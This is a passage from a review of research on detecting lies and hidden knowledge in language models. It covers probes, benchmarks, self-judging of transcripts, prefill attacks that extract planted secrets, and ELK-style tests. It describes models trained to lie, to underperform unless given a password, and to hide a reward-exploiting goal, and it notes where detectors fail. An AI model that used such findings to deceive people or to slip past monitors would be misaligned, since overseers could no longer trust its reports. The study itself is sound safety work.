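These probes did much worse on Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest replies, all written by the four models under test. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it is under no pressure to lie. Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions did little better than chance on most of the datasets when the cut-off was set to flag only 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

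In the hardest dataset, researchers first establish that a model can answer a hazardous question, then ask it only whether it knows the answer. The model often says it doesn't. It says the same about questions it really can't answer, so a lie and an honest reply can both read "I do not know the answer." A language model that judged transcripts was the best detector on the benchmark overall, but it could not detect these lies. The benchmark's own probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually ranked the honest replies as more deceptive than the lies.

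Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe on the model's middle layer and got an AUROC of 0.936, yet at the 1% cut-off it caught none of the 139 lies. The results differ because the AUROC compares the lies only with honest replies in the same dataset, while the cut-off comes from ordinary conversations. A developer who looked only at the AUROC would have missed this failure.

They then built a direction specifically for lies about knowledge. They took questions that the model can certainly answer and questions that nobody can, and followed each with the same scripted denial. The direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations, so it needs no examples of lies. On identically worded replies, it separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on a Mistral model, while random directions rarely scored above 0.73 and 0.76, respectively. It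 also narrowly beat random directions on a Qwen model but not on a Gemma model, where the test had only 34 lies.

This is a clear case of activations containing something that the reply leaves out. However, the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so the direction may partly be responding to the difference between the questions. The detector also covers only one kind of lie, and on two of the four models its average score across the benchmark was close to chance.

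With cut-offs that flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the best of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues compared caught 47% of the lies. That could still be useful against a model that lies often. If each lie had an independent 47% chance of being caught, a model that told ten lies would escape detection only about 0.2% of the time. But if a detector always misses one kind of lie, a model can keep telling that kind without being caught. One undetected lie can also be enough to cause serious harm, such as the loss of the diamond in the SmartVault.

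### Different lies and different styles

Natarajan and colleagues studied how much a probe's performance depends on the kind of lie. They tested probes on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, and the standard probe averaged an AUROC of only 0.689. They then wrote other pairs of instructions, many aimed at one type of deception, such as concealment or bluffing, and trained a probe on each pair. The single best probe, chosen on separate data, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

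The last figure is too optimistic as a forecast because they chose the winners after seeing the results, and the highest of many scores is partly luck. They then split each dataset in half. In 45% of cases, the probe that won on one half also won on the other, compared with about 6% by chance. They also tested probes on 16 invented datasets, each containing one known type of deception. The probe matching that type beat the standard one on 12 datasets but was among the three best on only 8, so the types overlap a good deal.

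In one example, a model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX. When the model answered truthfully, the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions about outright lies did not. On the dataset containing this example, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, and the best alternative reached 0.697.

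Natarajan and colleagues also trained a separate probe on labelled examples from each of the ten datasets, and nine of these probes scored at least 0.993. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the lies from the honest replies, and the failure is in transferring a probe from one kind of example to another. They advise developers to decide which kinds of deception they fear most and build probes for those. This is sensible for known risks, but it doesn't help with kinds of deception that nobody has anticipated.

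Mahadik and Skapars tried to make a single detector transfer better by having a model play honest and deceptive characters and building probes from the differences in its activations. These probes transferred better across most pairs of datasets in two small models. Al Zami and colleagues extended the method to larger models. On Llama-3.3-70B, the resulting direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes trained on one dataset. The method also transferred better than ordinary probes on two of the other three models, but worse on the Qwen model.

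Kumar tested whether probes for deception still work when the writing style changes. He trained probes on honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 3 models of four sizes, and all had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary text. He then asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a poet. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the average AUROC fell to 0.485. When he also trained the probe on four of the styles, its average on the other four rose to 0.983. Kumar concluded that narrow training data had caused the failure.

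But the second experiment also used a different layer. The table gives the largest model's averages for the four styles that were not in the retrained probe's training data.

| Layer | Training data | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Ordinary text | 0.485 |
| 34 | Ordinary text | 0.921 |
| 34 | Ordinary text and four other styles | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came with the change of layer, and the varied training data added about 0.06. This failure looks repairable, but a developer would have had to test other styles to find it, because the probes at both layers were nearly perfect on ordinary text. Changes of subject were harder to handle. At 27 billion parameters, the probe trained on factual answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers given under pressure that contradicted the model's own beliefs, and reading a different layer improved transfer between datasets only a little.

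### Asking the model about its own statements

A much simpler way to detect lies is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it contains a falsehood. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic compared this with more complicated methods. They had ELK in mind, so they allowed training on unrelated examples but not on labelled examples from the situations they tested.

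They used five settings.

| Setting | What the model lies about | Why it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | Answers to multiple-choice questions | The user seems to want the answer for something harmful |
| MASK | Facts that it knows | It is playing a role that gives it a reason to lie |
| Password Lock | Solutions to maths problems | Its training taught it to do worse unless the prompt contains a password |
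| Secret Side Constraint | An encrypted instruction that it is following | Its training taught it to deny knowing the instruction |
| Auditing game | Its goal of exploiting flaws in the system that rewards it | Its training taught it to hide the goal |

The first two settings used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic released it. For the others, researchers trained a Claude model to lie or to conceal something. Wang and colleagues count any statement that a model believes to be false as a lie, even if the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. They chose this broad definition because these are the falsehoods that someone with access to the model could in principle detect without outside knowledge.

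Asking the model to judge its own transcripts gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The method worked even on models that researchers had trained to lie. A model might deny knowing its encrypted instruction when a user asked, but it had not been trained to defend that denial when checking a quoted conversation for errors.

For the best method, Wang and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 unrelated scenarios in which it admits to harmful instructions or to an earlier lie. In one, an imaginary car mechanic confesses to having played down a dangerous brake fault. They then used a prompt that asked for complete honesty. The resulting model judged the original transcripts with an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.54 for a detector made by steering activations towards honesty.

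Truth probes did badly enough in early tests that Wang and colleagues stopped working on them. They had tried to replicate on Claude Haiku 3.5 a result that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got on Llama. A probe trained on pairs of instructions had an AUROC of 0.696 on role-played lies, compared with 0.964 in the original work. Reading only the last token raised the AUROC on Haiku to 0.816. The probes also transferred poorly to the lies in the auditing game.

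This is good evidence that developers should try simple questioning first, but weaker evidence against probes. Wang and colleagues tested probes on only one of their two base models, and they say the methods that failed might work with more development. Their best detector in the Harm Pressure setting was an internal one, a single sparse-autoencoder feature for "correct multiple-choice answer", which classified every reply correctly. But using it requires knowing in advance that the lies will be answers to multiple-choice questions.

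Asking the model also did well in a later contest. Aletheia's Quest, which Cadenza Labs and others ran in 2026, scored lie detectors on ten datasets that the contestants had not seen. In the track that allowed access to models' internals, the winning entry used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. Al Zami and colleagues' main detector would have come 16th of 30 on the eight datasets they could read.

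Wang and colleagues also measured how often the model's own answers were honest under each method. Without intervention, 27% of answers were honest on average. Training for honesty raised this to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65%. Further training of any kind might make a model forget how to lie, so they also tried training on code and ordinary web text, which had a clearly smaller effect.

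In practice, false alarms matter as much as average scores. In most settings, the lie detectors flagged about 5% of Claude's replies to ordinary requests. Some of those replies did contain mistakes, so the false alarm rate is lower, but nobody knows by how much. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that most of the detectors would be useful for searching stored conversations, though they were far from certain. Developers might also want to reward a model when an honest copy approves of its answers. But detectors can weaken when developers train a model against them, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether theirs would.

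### Audits of models with planted secrets

The lie detectors so far judge statements that a model has already made. An auditor may instead want to discover what a model is hiding. To compare ways of doing this, researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw or secret.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of language model that keep a secret. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows instructions written in Base64, a standard code for text, and refuses to reveal their contents. The last answers every question as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) and denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, is given one conversation and the output of one method for eliciting the secret, and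 tries to guess the secret.

The most effective methods relied on the model's text rather than its internals. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In another attack, the model writes the user's reply just after the assistant has invited the user to guess. These attacks revealed more than 90% of the secrets in the Base64 and gender settings. Training may have taught the model to keep the secret only when it starts a reply as the assistant. The attacks did much worse on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word, though asking for it in another language helped.

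Cywiński and colleagues also tried several internal methods. One was the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words that the model would predict if it stopped there. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, these methods helped in the Base64 and gender settings, but less than prefilling did. They helped less because a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret, which leaves little in its activations to find.

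The methods did better on ordinary requests that the model needed its secret to answer. As a check, the auditor received the same kind of information from the original model, before it was given a secret. This information didn't help, except a little in the Base64 setting, where the original model could already decode some of the text. The useful signal therefore came from what the model learned when the secret was planted.

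The logit lens produces a list of words that somebody still has to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) have trained language models to answer questions in ordinary language about activations given as input. They call these models activation oracles. An auditor could ask an oracle directly what a model is hiding. The oracle closely resembles the reporter in the 2021 report, and training it might also produce a human simulator.

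Unlike a lie detector, an auditor can also ask many times and follow up whatever looks suspicious. In the auditing game, Wang and colleagues' honesty prompts produced an honest answer about 10% of the time, and training for honesty produced one 36% of the time. If four attempts each had an independent 10% chance, at least one would succeed 34% of the time. In their experiments, four attempts with the best prompt succeeded more often than one attempt with the trained model in every setting except the one with the encrypted instruction.

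### Would a model's own lies look the same?

Planted secrets might be easier to find than secrets that a model develops by itself. Cywiński and colleagues planted each model's secret in one short round of training. They point out that a secret emerging over long and complicated training might be spread more widely through the network, which would make internal methods less effective.

An earlier draft of the work by Cywiński and colleagues shows how easily a test with a planted secret can mislead. They first trained two of the models on small datasets that contained little except the secret. This constantly biased the models' activations towards it, so internal methods looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They corrected this by mixing in at least ten times as many unrelated conversations.

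It can also be unclear whether a model trained to lie believes the opposite of what it says. Wang and colleagues had to argue that their model did in the Password Lock setting. When they had the model continue a conversation in the user's voice, the imagined user rejected 77% of wrong solutions, but also 40% of correct ones. According to Al Zami and colleagues, Cooney and colleagues (2026) found that existing models trained to lie often don't hold the belief they deny. Cooney and colleagues then built new models and verified the models' beliefs. Detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models, while a judge that read the model's written reasoning remained accurate.

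That result casts serious doubt on some of the high scores on planted lies, because the detectors may have been responding to the training rather than to a belief. Reading a model's written reasoning is a good alternative only while models reason in writing, and Natarajan and colleagues cite evidence that what models write doesn't always match how they reached an answer.

Pragmatists reply that researchers can't measure how many secrets a method finds unless they know what the secrets are, and planting them is the most direct way to know. Other evidence comes from behavior that nobody planted. Two of Wang and colleagues' settings used a released model that hadn't been specially trained to lie, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of behaving better in tests wasn't planted either. Wang and colleagues add that probing and steering have already been useful in audits of frontier models, although honesty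 may be harder to probe than other concepts.

They also find it somewhat encouraging that training a model to lie in one situation did not teach it to lie consistently everywhere, so consistent deception may not arise easily by default. However, they didn't try hard to build a model that lies consistently, and a model with its own reason to hide something might do so, in which case asking it to judge its own statements would reveal nothing.

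Even so, auditors need only one good lead. If a model confesses to a hidden goal in one reply out of 32, they can test whether it behaves as it said. This works for a tendency to add chocolate to recipes, one of the quirks in the auditing game, but not for a confession about something people have no way to check.

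## Does a probe find what the model believes?

A probe with a perfect AUROC uses something in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. That might be the model's belief, but it might also be how probable the text is, whether a reply follows instructions, or what some other person thinks, because all of these correlate with truth in most training data. The difference matters for lie detection because these correlations often fail when a model lies.

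### Are there any beliefs to read?

Some researchers deny that language models have beliefs. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Other sceptics doubt that a model's words refer to anything, or that it means to communicate anything with them. If a model has no beliefs, it never says anything it believes to be false, so there are no lies of that kind for a lie detector to find.

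Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that Shanahan confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, not people who believed true things, yet we track the truth in many areas as a by-product. A model trained only to predict text might likewise track the truth because doing so improves its predictions. This shows only that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that researchers may find nothing inside a model that counts as a belief, in which case they would stop talking about its beliefs.

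In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) try to avoid the dispute. They want access to whatever in a model's weights makes its predictions consistently successful, regardless of what it is called. This is close to how Christiano and colleagues described knowledge in 2021. But researchers still need a way to tell whether a probe has found it.

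*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a more ambitious goal, called "thought logging". A thought logging system would take the facts about an AI's algorithm, and perhaps about its surroundings, and list the AI's propositional attitudes as they change over time. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. In the SmartVault, the log might record both that the AI believes the diamond is gone and that it wants the owner to believe it is still there. A truth probe gives only one score for a sentence that a researcher has chosen. Chalmers presents thought logging as a challenge for researchers and calls it highly nontrivial.

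### Four standards for belief

Economists can measure a person's beliefs with bets. Someone who would rather be paid a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows thinks rain is more likely. This doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can read and change every activation in the model, and rerun it from exactly the same state.

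Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or gives them a level of confidence, and that helps determine the model's output. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

- Accuracy: what researchers read from the representation is mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings roughly obey logic and probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change them.
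- Uniformity: one method of reading works across different subjects.
- Use: the model uses the representation to produce its output, in the way one would expect of a belief.

Accuracy is required because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model succeeds, which they can't do if they are mostly false. We would learn an unknown language in a similar way, by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things such as whether it is raining. But this requirement limits the test to settled facts, since nobody can mark a model right or wrong on whether humans have free will. When a statement about a settled question is true, it is usually also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners.

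Azaria and Mitchell's probe fails on negated statements, which shows how easily a probe can learn the wrong property. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested that probe and CCS on LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, which they summarize in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. On common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probe fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negations, even when its training data included other negated sentences. Negations are easy to add to a dataset, but Herrmann and Levinstein expect other properties that coincide with truth to be harder to separate from it.

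Researchers can test whether a probe is coherent without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent probe shouldn't call both "even" and "odd" true. It should also give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". But a probe could pass these tests without finding what the model believes, because what is true in some imaginary world is also coherent, and what most Westerners believe is more or less coherent. The example of the stars also shows a weakness of two-way probes, which have to label a statement true or false even when the model can't know which it is. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticises the assumptions behind existing probes and proposes one with more than two classes.

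ELK depends most on the uniformity standard, because researchers want to train a probe on facts they know and then use it on questions they can't answer. Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's results, where affirmative and negated statements about cities had different truth directions. A representation could still count as uniform if its location changed predictably. For example, researchers might learn to read statements joined by "and" at a later layer than simple ones.

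To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change it and see whether the model's performance suffers. If they pushed "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommended taking a newspaper out in the rain, that would be evidence that it uses the representation as a belief. But it's often hard to say how the model's output should change. If researchers edit the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" more often than "are". Making a belief false has no fixed effect like this, because honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs but act on them differently.

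Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single standard is enough to identify a belief. CCS relies almost entirely on coherence, and Farquhar and colleagues showed how weak a requirement that is.

### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies CCS

CCS looks for a probe that gives a question's "Yes" text and "No" text probabilities that are confident and add up to 1. Take any feature h that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. It might be whether the question is about an animal. Now define a probe by

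p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

The CCS loss for each question is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0.

The first term is zero because the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The answer score, which averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), equals h. In this invented example, the probe therefore has the lowest possible loss while answering "yes" to every question about an animal and "no" to every other question.

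| Question | Right answer | About an animal (h) | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is Rome in Kenya? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

Burns and colleagues knew that reversing all of a probe's answers leaves the loss unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues prove that reversing only the answers to any chosen set of questions does too, even when the probabilities aren't exactly 0 or 1. Their proof uses a version of the loss corrected for a slight bias towards low probabilities. One can therefore turn any probe into another with the same loss that gives any desired list of answers.

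This refutes the idea that the loss itself picks out knowledge. But CCS won't necessarily find the wrong feature in practice, because a linear probe can't express every rule. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, so they don't differ in whether it is about an animal. A linear probe can therefore follow the rule above only if the activations also encode how that feature combines with the final "Yes" or "No". Which of the available features the probe learns depends on how prominent they are and how the probe is trained.

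### What CCS finds when another feature is prominent

Farquhar and colleagues tested which features CCS learns in practice, starting with the task of judging whether a film review is positive. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the accuracy of every unsupervised method at judging the reviews fell to 50%. The simpler methods mostly separated the prompts by the added word instead. CCS often did the same, and it identified the word with 100% accuracy in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

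They then replaced the stray words with an opinion. Each prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and included her opinion of the review, randomly chosen to be positive or negative. CCS and the simpler methods now predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting the review's real sentiment. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations, the real sentiment was still visible but less prominent than Alice's opinion.

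This resembles the failure that Christiano and colleagues feared, but the probe may not have represented Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it could have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one in her opinion. The prompt also encourages the model to agree with her.

A subtler version of the experiment avoids the repeated word. The prompt shows Alice identifying the topics of several texts. She answers correctly unless the topic is a company, when she deliberately gives the wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. The probe then reads the model's activations on a new text before Alice has answered. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give about companies but performed relatively well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answers.

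The wording of an ordinary prompt also mattered. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods did better on Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally. Researchers can reasonably choose the most accurate prompt when they know the answers, but they can't measure accuracy on questions that nobody can answer.

Roger's 2023 analysis of CCS, *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, reached a related conclusion. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Roger constructed several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. This is evidence that activations contain information about truth, but it also means that CCS doesn't identify a unique direction for it. Several accurate probes might agree on the questions people can check and disagree on the rest, like the two reporters in the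 SmartVault example.

Burns expected only a few directions to satisfy the consistency rule, which would let researchers examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues argue that there could be many. Representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs could be about as consistent as the model's own. They expect future unsupervised methods to have the same problem, even if they add more consistency rules.

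Their results count against searching for truth without labels, but not against probes in general, because an ordinary probe trained on the correct answers worked well in all of their experiments. What such a probe learns still depends on which examples have labels, and several studies in 2026 examined this.

### General and specific truth directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes trained on labelled statements transfer between kinds of truth. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts about fictional worlds ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others but failed on two further datasets designed to test lying.

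The first of these contained sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice science question, recorded its answer, and then asked again after adding a biography of an expert who preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. But a model that defers to an expert may have changed its mind rather than lied. Llama switched on only 8.5% of the questions, and less often when it was more confident, which fits either explanation equally well. The results were similar when they kept only the questions that the model had first answered correctly, or confidently.

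The other dataset reversed the usual relationship between truth and honesty. Its prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted true ones as lies. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both this dataset and the sycophantic lies. A probe trained on the reversed dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. This isn't very surprising, because its training labels marked false statements as honest. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would score zero on the reversed dataset. The test therefore shows that existing probes don't reliably track the user's expectations, but not necessarily that they fail to find a belief.

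When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all of the datasets together, it did well on every one. So the activations did contain a general direction, which probes trained on one dataset had missed. The researchers also removed the general directions from the activations and found others that worked for one kind of truth but performed close to chance on the rest. They conclude that a model has truth directions at many levels of generality, and that a probe trained on narrow data picks up a mixture of them.

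They could also predict how well a probe would transfer. The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the angle between them, which counts all 8,192 activations equally. But the data varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. A comparison weighted by how much the activations vary explained 98% of the differences in transfer, against 56% for the ordinary angle. Some probes that looked unrelated by angle were therefore similar in the ways that affect their answers.

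The general direction meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity but did badly on their standard of use. Ying and colleagues shifted a smaller Llama model's activations along various directions and measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer to a factual question over a wrong one. Most of the specific directions slightly strengthened that preference, while the general direction slightly weakened it. Ying and colleagues suggest this is because the general direction mixes facts with sycophancy, while the test contained only facts. The effects were small, and only one general direction was tested this way. Still, the direction that works best for reading truth across subjects may not be the one the model uses when it answers.

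### Whose belief counts during role-play?

A language model can play characters with opposite beliefs, such as a climate scientist and a conspiracy theorist. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's "default belief", the answer that the ordinary assistant consistently gives when it has no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says that the Earth is flat. To check the default belief, they ask the assistant each question five times, and they keep only questions that it answers correctly. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user sees the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. Someone who thinks that a model's beliefs change with its character could reject the definition and say that a probe that tracks the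 flat-earther's beliefs is working properly.

Three models played 15 characters, including an astrologer, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. The dataset contains 8,916 answers, half from the characters and half from the ordinary assistant. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, and most of the earlier probes separated true from false well. But every false answer followed a character's prompt, so the probes could do this just by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore also inserted the assistant's true answers after the characters' prompts.

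They also built three tests in which truth goes against something that usually accompanies it.

- Likelihood: the prompt contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model considers the next wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- Persona belief: the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.
- Compliance: the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

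The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for some of the probes.

| Training data | Answers after their own prompts | All answers after the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
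| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including answers that disobey instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. On the compliance test, all but one scored below 0.5, and that one did very badly on the ordinary role-play answers. These probes had largely learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which helps explain why probes can do well on a deception benchmark and then fail when the instructions change.

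Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row on facts about cities, translations and chemical elements, along with questions that the prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. They inserted both the right and the wrong answer after each of these questions and labelled each answer by whether it was correct, so neither obedience nor likelihood could predict the label. The 0.976 on the role-playing characters is stronger evidence than the perfect score on the compliance test, because the training was designed to achieve that perfect score but included no role-playing characters. The probe scored at least 0.900 on both versions of the role-play test on all three models.

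Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the probe trained on "Did you lie?" had nearly perfect scores on all three special tests, but it scored only 0.171 when all the answers followed the character's prompt. Something else must have caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know what.

The models with verified beliefs, on which activation-based detectors did so badly, come from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026). On 31 other models, which lied because a prompt told them to, the same detectors had done better the more capable the model was. For the models with verified beliefs, a judge that read their written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

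### When a truth probe works backwards

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why a model that has learned to deceive may not have hidden the truth or stopped representing it, even if a truth probe scores well below 0.5 on it.

In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value. If we train a probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are the same in every example, so the labels can't determine which one the probe learns. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". With a rival, the two are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit must have an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer.

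The remedy is to train the probe on conversations with both allies and rivals. Jayabahu compared the two kinds of training at the last layer of several models, always testing on conversations with rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC after training on allies only | AUROC after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
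| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives every rival the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The true bit was easy to read in all of these models, even when the probe trained on allies was almost perfectly wrong. The last row shows that a probe trained on allies doesn't always reverse. Training on both used about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so part of the improvement may come from the extra data.

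A second experiment shows that a probe can do well on ordinary conversations and still fail when the model is told to deceive. Jayabahu gave one Llama model different instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. For one instruction, a newly trained probe and a probe kept from another instruction were both perfectly accurate on conversations with allies. When both were tested on the same conversations with rivals, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the old one 0.986. A developer who retrained the probe for each prompt might have thought that the model's representation of truth had reversed, when most of the difference came from the probe.

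Because the prompt states the bit, the successful probes may just have read a copy of it. Jayabahu ran a second version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which suggests it was reading the result of a calculation. But no model in the second version deceived rivals reliably, so this version isn't a full test of the original claim. A probe from the first version also scored as low as 0.282 on the second without retraining.

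A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. When Jayabahu pushed the rewarded Gemma model's activations along the successful direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In the Gemma model that had only been told to deceive, the worse probe's direction changed the answers more than the better probe's did. Ying and colleagues' experiments also showed that the best direction for reading the truth wasn't the best for changing what the model said.

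These experiments support the claim that information about truth is often present in activations, even when a probe fails to find it. In each case, the researchers recovered it by adding labelled examples in which truth differed from whatever the probe had been following. This is practical when someone has identified the confounder and can construct such examples. But Jayabahu notes that developers may have no labelled examples of deception from a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe offers some hope, because it was trained only on simple facts and forced wrong answers, yet detected falsehoods from characters it had never seen.

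What a well-informed person believes is a much harder confounder to remove in this way, because it matches the truth in all of these labels, as it did for the SmartVault's reporter. To separate the two, researchers would need labelled examples in which the model is right and well-informed people are wrong.

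## Do the methods work on questions people cannot check?

A direct test of ELK would use questions that a model gets right and well-informed people get wrong. But somebody has to know the right answers to score a probe, and ELK is about questions that people can't answer.

Researchers simulate questions people cannot check by using questions with known answers. They withhold some of the answers from the method and use those only for scoring. They have also trained models to answer wrongly, tampered with the measurements an observer relies on, and used a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

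A human simulator would fail such a test if it copied an observer who gets some of the questions wrong, but would pass if it copied somebody who knows all the answers.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Given "23 + 45 = 78", the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob. In another dataset, Bob assumes each region's largest city is its capital. The researchers trained eight base models separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models with up to 12 billion parameters.

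Each dataset has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum. The easiest quarter of the questions count as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. In the main experiment, a linear probe is trained on correct labels for Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, where the model also stops telling the truth. As in Jayabahu's game, the training labels match both the truth and the answer the model is about to give.

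Mallen and colleagues measure success by the share of the gap recovered:

(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers but scored against the truth. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions. With a hypothetical floor of 0.50 and ceiling of 0.90, a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 recovers 0.20/0.40, or half the gap.

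The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling when it was trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's, and 75% when Bob's questions were also harder. In the harder test, the floor averaged 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79. A probe trained on the correct answers to Bob's questions recovered 98%. The models had therefore kept almost all of the information about the correct answers, even though they had learned to give wrong ones.

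Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one, testing only on questions like those the probes were trained on. A developer could therefore use this rule without knowing the answers to any of Bob's questions.

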